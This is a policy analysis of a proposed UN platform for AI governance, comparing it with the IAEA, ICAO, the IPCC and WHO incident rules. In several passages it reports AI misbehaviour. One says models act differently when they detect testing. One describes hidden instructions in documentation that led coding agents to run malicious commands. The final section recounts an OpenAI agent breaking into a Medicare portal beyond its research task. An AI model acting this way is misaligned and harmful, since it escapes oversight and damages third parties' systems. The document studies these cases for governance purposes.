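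The plan's "oversight authority" is therefore realistic only if it means public questioning, not a right to inspect or to stop work. The experts use the phrase for both. Elsewhere in the WIC report they recommend combining voluntary guidelines with binding treaties. Starting with the voluntary part is sensible and has worked before. The UN's climate panel, for instance, existed before the climate convention. But time alone does not turn voluntary cooperation into legal duties, and the plan gives countries with leading AI companies little extra reason to ratify a treaty.

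### Where the IAEA and ICAO got their authority

The experts want to apply lessons from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to the platform. Each organisation got its powers from the treaty that created it.

States founded the IAEA in 1957 under its own Statute. It reports to the UN but is not one of its specialised agencies. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 strengthened the agency's role and supplied the framework for international inspections. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are inspections and record-keeping to check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each country also signs an agreement with the IAEA that sets out what inspectors may see, so an inspector's right to enter a plant comes from the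 country's own commitments. In return, countries get access to civilian nuclear technology.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) sets out the limits of the IAEA's authority in a comparison of governance systems. The agency has been much better at finding violations than at ending them. A country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. Wider inspection rights depend on an additional protocol that countries may decline to sign. The IAEA's board can refer a violation to the Security Council, but any permanent member can block the response. The board declared Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the violations.

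The more serious difficulty for AI is that the platform would need to inspect the leading powers themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. It exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union did inspect each other's missile sites, but under treaties between themselves, such as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Those treaties are a closer precedent for inspecting leading AI laboratories than the IAEA, and they did not need a universal organisation.

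ICAO's authority comes instead from the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the organisation and allowed its council to adopt safety standards. A country that does not follow a standard has to notify ICAO of the difference, but ICAO can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Under Article 33 of the convention, countries must accept each other's aircraft and crew certificates if these meet ICAO's minimum standards. If a country's certificates fall short, other countries can bar its airlines from their airports. Governments follow the standards mainly because they want their airlines to fly abroad.

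This is the more promising model for AI because it gives even countries that dislike international oversight a reason to comply. If many governments allowed the sale of an AI system only after it had passed recognised safety tests, foreign developers would have to have their systems tested or lose customers. This would work to some extent even if a developer's home country had never joined the platform. The experts call for mutual recognition of test results in high-risk uses, and want major economies to go first, but they do not connect this recognition with market access, the link that gives the aviation rules their force.

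The comparison with aircraft has limits. An aircraft has to land, and officials can hold it when it does. But people can download an AI model once its developer has published it, and a company can use a dangerous model internally without selling it. Rules on sales would leave both cases to national law or a stronger treaty.

### Borrowing from several institutions

The experts warn that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". They argue that AI can generate content, act with some autonomy, keep changing and spread through every sector, so its risks reach further and are harder to define.

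*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Common objections to an "IAEA for AI" included the UN Advisory Body's points about detection and private industry. Researchers also objected that AI develops faster than institutions can respond and that governments do not agree on the risks. Hatz found that many researchers reject copying any single institution and that several prefer to combine functions from a number of them. The WIC experts also combine functions from several institutions, on a larger scale than most.

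However, they rarely act on this warning. All 25 rows of the appendix cite existing arrangements, but almost none explain what would have to change for AI. For monitoring frontier models, the appendix cites the IAEA's verification and reporting. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out, whereas a test of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. An AI inspectorate with the same legal powers as the IAEA would therefore still have weaker evidence.

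Some researchers whose work Hatz reviewed are more hopeful. Baker, who studied how states verified nuclear arms agreements, thinks the problem could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on physical things such as AI chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also consider chips useful for control, because they are tangible and few companies make them. But they note that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that controls on chips may fail once someone has released a trained model.

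The necessary verification tools are also not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys proposals for international control of computing power and finds that all of them rely on tools that are not yet good enough for enforcement, such as meters built into chips or cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. The WIC experts want international management of computing power and chips but do not propose a way to verify it. A treaty drafted now could require reports and access for testers, but not the technical proof that would let rivals trust each other's reports.

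Combining parts of several institutions creates another problem, because the parts of each one depended on each other. Countries accepted nuclear inspections partly to get nuclear technology, and they follow aviation standards partly to keep their routes. The proposed framework also offers benefits, chiefly technology, money and training for developing countries, but these would go mostly to countries without frontier laboratories, which need the least persuasion. The heaviest duties would fall on the United States and China.

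### What the experts left undecided

More than 30 experts discussed a draft of the report in Beijing on 12 September 2025. According to China Daily (2025), they praised its overview but asked for more specific mechanisms that were easier to implement, and a better balance between foresight and feasibility. The final version, published eight weeks later, still has no voting rules, budget, staffing plan or timetable for the platform.

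The voting rules matter most, since the WIC experts want both equal participation and fast action in emergencies. An assembly of 193 states cannot decide over a weekend whether to call for a halt to a training run. A smaller council could, but states would have to agree on who sits on it. The IAEA and ICAO both have governing councils that reserve seats for countries that lead in the technology or industry. A similar rule for AI might make the platform acceptable to the United States and China, but it would somewhat weaken the sovereign equality on which the experts base their case for the UN.

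The platform's cost would depend on what it does. A small secretariat could collect and compare national reports, but testing frontier models would take a great deal of computing power and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. The platform would compete with every other UN activity for money if it were funded from the UN's regular budget. Voluntary contributions would make it depend on a few rich states or on the companies it was supposed to monitor.

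*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the same month as the WIC report, is more precise. It provides for an executive council that would adopt the budget and approve inspections at short notice. The council would also appoint a director-general for four years, renewable once, and could recall the appointee. These provisions are part of a far more restrictive plan, and governments may never accept them, but they give negotiators something definite to amend. The WIC experts' vagueness is understandable, since detailed rules might have divided such a large group of contributors, but it makes the platform's likely effectiveness almost impossible to judge.

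The experts' only comment on timing is that duties could develop gradually. The WIC's next summit, in November 2026, focused mainly on open-source AI. Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang and Li Junhua, the UN under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, spoke at the opening. The main new document was an initiative on open AI with 18 proposals, some on security and governance, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). Neither account mentions the UN platform. The coming review of the Global Digital Compact would be a natural occasion for a government to propose it.

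The largest gap in the proposal is how to deal with a leading AI power that stays outside. The experts complain that major countries can dominate international agendas or withdraw from them. They propose continuous public evaluations that would damage the reputation of a country that left. These might embarrass a member, but they would have little effect on a government that had decided never to join.

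Without the United States, the platform could still support training, common standards and the exchange of incident reports among its members. But it would have no access to American laboratories, and China would then have a strong reason to refuse inspections that its main rival did not face. Oversight of frontier models could therefore fail in both countries, even if 190 other states had signed the convention.

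One alternative is to start with the two leading powers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for an international AI agency convened by the UN. The United States and China would start negotiating immediately, aiming to have an initial agency by 2028. This deals directly with the problem of a leading power being absent, but it also gives two countries the first say over rules for everyone, the kind of arrangement the WIC experts want the UN to prevent.

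Nuclear history suggests that the leading powers will judge a plan first by how it affects their relative position. In 1946 the United States presented the UN with the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later only because the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. American officials could easily see a platform designed mostly in Beijing as an attempt to secure Chinese dominance, especially while the experts leave open who would control its decisions.

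## Scientific assessment and dialogue between governments

The UN platform in the WIC report is only a proposal, but two UN bodies that could supply it with evidence and debate already exist. They are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The General Assembly set the terms of both without a vote on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The WIC experts would keep both bodies and give them more to do.

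### What the General Assembly created

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must publish a summary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. They can also publish shorter briefs on particular topics and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. They assess existing research, and the Assembly gave them no power to test AI systems or demand information from companies.

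The Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 members for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

Neither body may deal with military AI. The Assembly provided no new money, so the Secretary-General has to support both bodies from existing resources and voluntary contributions. The donors to the Panel's first report were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

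The Global Dialogue takes place alongside another UN conference for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The UN General Assembly listed seven subjects for it, including safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in skills and computing power, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. Governments do not have to approve it, so they can take part without making commitments.

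### The vote on the members

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates before Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40, according to the Inquirer. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, the United Nations reported. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. Russia, China and American allies voted in favour, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

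The United States had let the resolution creating the Panel pass without a vote six months earlier. Its representative now said, in remarks quoted by the Inquirer, that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. She also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

The first objection hardly applies to a panel that can only summarise research, though it would apply fully to a UN platform with oversight powers. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because the Assembly required published criteria but did not require the Secretary-General to explain why he preferred one candidate to another. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that speaks at the UN together with China, had also called for transparent selection on merit, but it welcomed the 40 names, and its speaker regretted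 that anyone had asked for a vote.

The members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and eight members are from African countries. The Panel's elected co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. American scientists sit on the Panel despite their government's opposition, but that opposition makes Washington less likely to act on what the Panel writes.

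### The Panel's first report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. In about three months, its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. They reviewed existing studies, data and company documents, cited nearly 400 references, and ran no experiments of their own. The report represents their broad consensus, but no member has to endorse every point.

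Their central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many disciplines, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, it rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. Once a test becomes too easy, it can no longer distinguish between very capable models.

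According to the Panel, several problems make safety testing even harder. Developers design most of the tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also fail in ways that a test of a single model would miss, especially when many agents interact. The members conclude that there is no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

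They also found that very few countries can do anything about this directly. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the total. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the staff to assess a frontier model.

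The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, standards and company commitments, but found that their effects are rarely measured. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can decide now on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps find it is too late to intervene.

The members call existing venues for talks between developers, governments and scientists, such as the AI summits and standards bodies, "thematic, partial and ad hoc". They describe a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for holding such talks continuously and with every country, alongside the other venues. This supports the WIC proposal for a permanent place to talk, but not the authority to set standards or oversee states, which the WIC experts also want their platform to have.

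The Panel is open about what it does not know. Its members could not say with confidence:

- whether gains on individual tasks will raise the productivity of whole economies, or what AI will do to employment;
- how far AI increases the risk that terrorists or other private groups will cause a pandemic;
- how large AI's full environmental costs are, from mining to discarded hardware;
- whether existing rules and commitments on AI work;
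- how private conversations with AI add up to effects on society.

The fourth gap is a problem for anyone designing a global framework, because a UN body has little basis for choosing which national rules to spread if nobody knows which ones work.

The report contains little that is new to governments with their own AI institutes, but it is more useful to governments without one. A ministry in Burkina Faso or Uganda now has an assessment that one of its own country's scientists helped write, and no longer has to rely on what American or Chinese companies tell it. The co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

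The Panel's next briefs may cover the environment, child safety, governance instruments and uses of AI in fields such as finance and the courts. The members left room for other topics but did not name loss of control or the testing of frontier models, although these are among the gravest problems in their report.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The Global Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the Panel published its report. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! analysis by the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns, reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the meeting. Before it began, the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* also listed Guterres, Assembly president Annalena Baerbock and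 Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, among the leading participants.

The three scholars looked for a shared understanding of the problem in the governments' statements, but did not find one in human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay said they wanted AI to be based on international human rights law. The statements from Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. The statement from the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia launched in 2024, did not either.

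China's position reached the meeting partly through those two groups. Neither mentioned human rights, which fits China's emphasis on sovereignty and development, but a joint statement is weak evidence of what any one member thinks. Uruguay, for example, had spoken for the Group of 77 and China in New York that February, but its own statement in Geneva referred to human rights. Japan also did not mention human rights, so the division was not simply between democracies and other states.

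Governments often called for some coordination of their rules, but EJIL: Talk! reports that they said very little about where states could deal with AI as a risk to peace or security. Access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, was the only recurring theme that the scholars thought could lead to commitments. Chinese diplomats also put development first when they discuss AI. A forum that every country attends will give most of its time to what most countries want, and few of them have a frontier laboratory.

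The Geneva meeting produced no agreed commitments, nor did the General Assembly design it to. The scholars still value it as the first forum with an Assembly mandate where all governments and other participants can discuss AI governance. They expect it to connect existing initiatives rather than replace them, and to let governments compare their approaches. That is a reasonable standard for a first meeting, but more should be expected by the third or fourth.

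The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation. The Panel will present what the United Nations (2026) calls its first comprehensive report. The co-chairs must also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the coming review of the Global Digital Compact. This is a harder task than the previous Dialogue had, and the first real test of whether the process can produce a text that governments accept.

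During the same review, the Assembly can decide whether and how the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Governments could use the review to try to add the WIC experts' ideas to the two bodies' terms, or to weaken either body.

### A public role for the Panel

In their report, the World Internet Conference experts propose two changes, which they call "Scientific Assessment + Tiered Dialogue". Under the first, the Panel would lead a worldwide public education service on AI. Its network would use many languages and media and pay particular attention to young people, teachers, community organisations and developing countries. The experts argue that people who understand AI can take part in governing it, that governance needs public trust, and that policymakers need to know more science.

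Education about AI needs to improve. The Panel found that schools and employers have been slow to adopt it, that existing programmes concentrate on technical skills, and that few have been independently evaluated. It also found that teaching should suit learners' age, education and culture. This supports having many local programmes, with the Panel supplying reliable material, rather than one global service under its direction.

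Language would be a particular problem. Machine translation is the cheapest way to reach people in hundreds of languages, but the United Nations report gives examples of serious errors. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, translation software has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A public service on AI safety would need human translators, and the Panel has no budget for them.

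The role could also harm the Panel's main work. Forty people with other jobs can produce a report each year, but running an education network would take a permanent staff. Teaching the public also involves choosing what to emphasise, and governments that disliked the choice could more easily dismiss the Panel's scientific findings as advocacy. UNESCO, whose education programmes are the experts' model for the service, seems better suited to run it, and the Panel could check the content for accuracy.

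### Matching the level of talks to the risk

The second change is to dialogue between governments, where the experts want the UN to discuss each risk at a level that matches its seriousness. Specialists would handle routine risks, and international or regional professional organisations would join them when a risk affected a particular sector. For very sensitive or systemic risks, national representatives would meet, with heads of government if necessary. A new mechanism, supported by the Panel, would identify and classify frontier risks and give early warning of them.

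A weakness described in the Panel's report can serve as an example. Many programmers use AI agents that read documentation and existing code before they act. By hiding instructions in that material, attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. The risk might move through the levels like this:

1. Security researchers and AI developers exchange details of the technique and work on defences. No minister needs to attend.
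2. Banks begin to let similar agents change their payment software. The weakness now threatens a whole sector, so banking supervisors and the bodies that set payment standards join the talks.
3. An attacker uses the weakness to stop payments in several countries on the same day. Ministers take over, and perhaps heads of government, because they may have to restrict a service that millions of people use.

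The sequence is sensible, and it would spare senior officials from discussing problems that engineers can solve. But someone must decide when a risk moves up a level, and the governments with a stake in the decision would disagree. The developer's home country would probably want to keep the matter among specialists, to protect the company and avoid blame. A country whose banks were exposed would want ministers involved before anyone attacked the banks. The experts do not say who would settle this disagreement.

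Two of the arrangements the proposal cites elsewhere as models differ on who decides how serious an event is. On the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs up to level 7, the country where an accident happens normally rates it. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4 and did not raise it to the maximum until a month later. Under the International Health Regulations, the head of the World Health Organization decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, after consulting a committee of experts. The health model suits AI better because a government cannot keep the official rating of a risk low on its own.

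The Panel could serve as the expert committee, since its mandate allows it to assess how serious a risk is and how good the evidence is. Deciding that heads of government must meet would be a political act, which would be difficult to reconcile with the Panel's duty not to prescribe policy. A UN official would have to make that decision, and states would need to agree beforehand on which official would do so and what criteria they would apply.

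Even with a classifier, the arrangement would miss some serious risks. If the attacker in the example were a state's armed forces, the case might fall outside the Panel's and the Dialogue's remit, because the Assembly excluded military AI. Investigators often need weeks or months to identify who was behind a cyberattack, so officials might not know whether the UN bodies could discuss it. The arrangement could also miss harms that develop slowly. The Panel warns that fabricated images and text may gradually weaken people's ability to tell true from false, but there may never be a sudden event that would move this risk to a higher level.

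### The comparison with the climate panel

The WIC experts cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their precedent for tiered dialogue. The IPCC's tiers are layers of documents, from long technical reports to short summaries for policymakers, and do not determine which officials meet. The IPCC is a much closer comparison for the Scientific Panel.

| | Scientific Panel | IPCC |
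|---|---|---|
| Who decides on its reports | The General Assembly set a yearly report in advance | Its 195 member governments agree on each report and its outline |
| Who writes them | 40 appointed members | Hundreds of scientists, whom governments and observer organisations nominate |
| Who approves the summary | The members | Governments, line by line |
| Time between main reports | One year | About six to eight years |

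The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988. Its authors assess published research, as the Scientific Panel does, and then send drafts to other experts and to governments for review. Government delegates then have to agree on the summary for policymakers by consensus, sentence by sentence. The authors attend to make sure that every change is consistent with the science in the full report.

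This procedure is slow, and delegates can use it to soften a finding. But a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily call it false in later negotiations. No government has approved the Scientific Panel's findings, and the United States, which voted against appointing its members, can ignore the findings with little consequence.

For AI, the drawbacks of line-by-line approval would still outweigh the benefits. The Panel wrote, for example, that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". Given the division over human rights in Geneva, delegates might argue for days over those two words. The time required would be an even bigger problem. The IPCC completed its fifth assessment in November 2014 and its sixth in March 2023. Even its special report on 1.5 degrees of warming, which governments requested in December 2015, took until October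 2018.

As a compromise, governments could approve only a page or two of the most important findings, by a fixed deadline, and leave the rest to the Panel. They could do this at the talks on common understandings in New York without changing the Panel's mandate.

### Ten months between Dialogues

The yearly schedule is quick by UN standards but slow compared with AI progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures that progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). That July, the Panel had put the doubling time at four to seven months.

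A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* in *t* months. The Geneva and New York meetings are ten months apart. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that is about 2.8 doublings, or a nearly sevenfold increase. The table gives growth for other intervals and for both ends of the Panel's range.

| Interval | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
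|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 months | 2.7 times | 5.7 times | 6.9 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 10.1 times |

By November 2026, public models could manage METR's harder tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend holds, that figure will reach about 85 hours, or roughly two working weeks, when governments meet in May. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, the same trend would produce 20 doublings, an increase by a factor of about a million. This is not a forecast, but it shows why the Assembly could not simply copy the IPCC's timetable.

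A sevenfold increase in time horizon does not make a model seven times as dangerous. The measure covers mostly software work, a model that succeeds half the time is still unreliable, and the trend may slow. Still, the Panel's figures were soon out of date. The best score it gave for Humanity's Last Exam was 45 per cent. Four months later, Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, though its model could use tools such as web search, which may account for part of the difference.

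More frequent reporting would fix much of this without a new resolution. If the Panel spaced its annual report and its two updates to the Assembly evenly, governments would hear from it every four months. At METR's rate, time horizons would then slightly more than double in each interval, instead of growing sevenfold. The Panel could also publish a short brief after a major new model or a serious incident. These briefs would have to be narrow, because the Panel's first report took its members three months of intensive work.

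Interim reports would not make governments decide any faster. A brief published in January 2027 could warn of a new danger, but the Dialogue would not meet until May, and talks on a common response could take years. Governments could save time by agreeing in advance on what would trigger action. They might decide, for example, that ministers would meet within two weeks of evidence that any model had a certain ability. Governments would then finish the long negotiation before the danger appeared, and the Panel would report whether the evidence met the agreed test.

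The Panel also cannot report on unpublished evidence. Some of the most important evidence is in developers' own test results, including results for models they use internally but have not released. Monthly briefs would still depend on what the companies chose to disclose.

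## Monitoring frontier models, reporting incidents and stopping dangerous work

The World Internet Conference experts want to require companies and research institutes to carry out standardised risk assessments while they develop AI models, allocate computing power and use data, and to disclose the results. They also propose other safety mechanisms, including common definitions of risk and an international procedure for stopping research that could cause a catastrophe.

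| Mechanism | Who supplies the information | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Governments | Governments, by negotiation | A common scale of risk |
| Common tests and mutual recognition | Developers and testers | Standards bodies set standards, governments accept certificates | One test can serve several countries |
| Monitoring of frontier models | Developers and joint testing platforms | Not stated | Warnings and cross-border reports |
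| Incident reporting | Companies and research institutes | Not stated | Early warning to other countries |
| Rules for chips, computing power, data and algorithms | Not stated | Governments, by agreement | Less misuse and fairer access |
| Emergency action | Not stated | Not stated | Suspended research, halted deployment, frozen funds |

The experts specify less about the more severe measures. A regulator can use a common risk scale even if no international body applies it, but a power to suspend research is useless until governments know who holds it.

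### Risk categories and safety tests

Governments need shared categories before they can exchange warnings. If one country calls a risk "major" and another calls it "high", neither knows how urgent the other's warning is. The experts take as their model the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, on which each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

That scale rates events that have already happened, using measures such as how much radiation people received. An AI scale would also have to rate systems that have not yet harmed anyone, and the right grade would depend on their use. A model that finds flaws in software poses little risk in a classroom exercise, but much more as an agent with internet access and no supervision. Governments would therefore have to grade a model together with its permissions and use, and revise the grade when either changed.

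The experts propose open testing platforms, question sets and assessment tools that any national regulator could use. They also want regular joint tests of the leading models, with published results. A regulator with ten staff could hardly test a frontier model without shared tools. But developers can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes its scores much less informative.

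Some tests are also dangerous to publish. Testers need questions about the hardest steps in making a biological weapon to find out whether a model can help someone make one. The experts want more countries to join tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but giving the questions to 193 governments would make a leak likely. Instead, a few approved laboratories could hold the questions, admit testers from any country and send the results to every government.

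Mutual recognition would come next. Suppose a laboratory in Singapore certifies a model that helps doctors read X-rays, and Kenya accepts the certificate. Kenya saves the cost of testing, but it has to trust that the laboratory used images like those from Kenyan clinics. The developer may update the model a month later, and the certificate would then no longer describe the product on sale. Aviation regulators handle this by certifying a particular design and requiring approval for significant changes. An AI certificate would need to name a version and a use, and expire when either changed. The experts propose regular reviews of the standards but do not discuss updates to certified models.

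### From the developer to other governments

The experts call for a "globally participatory mechanism" to monitor frontier models through joint tests, standard indicators of risk and checks for misuse. They do not settle whether developers would have to cooperate. In one chapter they want to encourage "proactive disclosure", which sounds voluntary, and in another they would require companies to share information.

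A compulsory system would need national laws, because a UN body has no direct authority over companies. A developer would report to its own government, the government would report to the UN platform, and the platform would warn other countries. The developer might withhold a report to protect its reputation, and its government might do the same to protect a valuable industry. The system would work only if other countries had some way to detect unreported incidents.

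Monitoring would begin during development, which is the best part of this proposal. An agent can damage other people's systems while its developer is still training or testing it, but many regulators wait until a company offers a product to the public.

The experts also want international rules for the computing power, data, algorithms and chips that developers depend on. They aim to reduce misuse "at its source" and to give countries fairer access. These aims can conflict because wider access to chips makes monitoring harder. Inspectors can watch a hundred large data centres more easily than ten thousand small ones. Governments could limit the problem by sharing time on large, monitored computers instead of distributing chips, though the recipients would then depend on whoever ran the computers.

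Two further mechanisms deal with misuse. Standards bodies would coordinate digital watermarks and other labels for AI-generated content, and countries would share a database for tracing it. The experts cite China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, as a reference. Labels help with honest users and large platforms, but a criminal can use a model that adds no label. Police forces would exchange information on threats and follow standard procedures for electronic evidence. The experts' template for this is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty that China has not joined. That is an odd choice for a UN-centred plan, because the UN's own cybercrime convention had opened for signature in Hanoi two weeks before the experts presented their report.

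### How states report outbreaks and nuclear accidents

The experts borrow from health and nuclear safety for incident reporting. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a national authority has 48 hours to assess an urgent event. If the event may be an international emergency, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment.

A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification. For most others, officials answer four questions:

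1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two positive answers are enough to require a report, so the country has to report before it knows how bad the outbreak is, and it continues to send details afterwards. WHO can also ask the country to confirm news reports or other unofficial information, and the country must give a first reply within 24 hours.

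Governments agreed to these rules after China was slow to report SARS in 2003, and the results have been mixed. WHO's office in China learned of the first COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a Wuhan government website. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and received it on 3 January. The right to use unofficial sources therefore proved valuable, but the reply took longer than a day. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. An independent panel later concluded that too many governments then waited through February before taking strong action.

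Countries can also suffer for reporting promptly. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many governments banned flights from southern Africa. If a government reports a dangerous AI model, other countries could similarly ban its companies' products. An AI agreement would need to limit such reactions, or at least treat a company that reports a fault better than one that hides it.

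The nuclear rules came from a more obvious failure. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, Soviet officials said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. It covers accidents that could send a significant amount of radioactive material into another country. The state responsible must tell affected countries "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the convention sets no deadline in hours.

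Japan told the agency about the emergency at Fukushima on the day of the earthquake in March 2011. South Korea later complained that Japan had not warned it before releasing slightly radioactive water into the sea. The convention worked less well in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no country reported one. The amounts reaching Europe were too small to endanger health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to notify under the convention even if the release was its own.

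In both fields, outsiders may discover what a government conceals, because patients turn up in hospitals and radioactive particles reach foreign detectors. After an AI incident, however, the clearest evidence may be in the developer's own records.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), OpenAI was using the model for internal training and evaluation, without all the safeguards in its public products.

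Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents released to parliament. The agent first failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got the server to carry out instructions without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

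Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, about 54 days after it happened, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company began that review after another incident involving its agents, at the software platform Hugging Face in July. It told nobody in Australia for another 29 days, until it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

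According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help governments decide how developers should disclose such incidents.

The table applies four reporting rules to the case, counting from 12 August. It assumes that the incident met each rule's threshold, that both state laws were in force and that, under the international rules, OpenAI told the US government at once.

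| Rule | Who would notify whom | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Health model, 48 hours plus 24 hours | US government to the UN platform | 15 August |
| Nuclear model, "forthwith" | US government to Australia, directly or through the UN platform | No fixed date |
| New York's RAISE Act, 72 hours | OpenAI to New York officials | 15 August |
| California's SB 53, 15 days | OpenAI to California officials | 27 August |
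| What happened | OpenAI to Services Australia | 10 September |

Under the health deadline, the warning would have come 26 days earlier, but still 57 days after the breach. Most of the delay came from OpenAI's failure to notice what its agent had done, which a reporting deadline cannot fix. Developers would also need a duty to monitor their agents while they run and to look for intrusions within days.

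The two state laws would have helped Australia even less. The RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027, and neither law requires officials to pass a report to a foreign government. The incident might not have counted under California's SB 53, which covers such things as a catastrophe, a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a foreign government's server and reads some files probably falls outside these categories.

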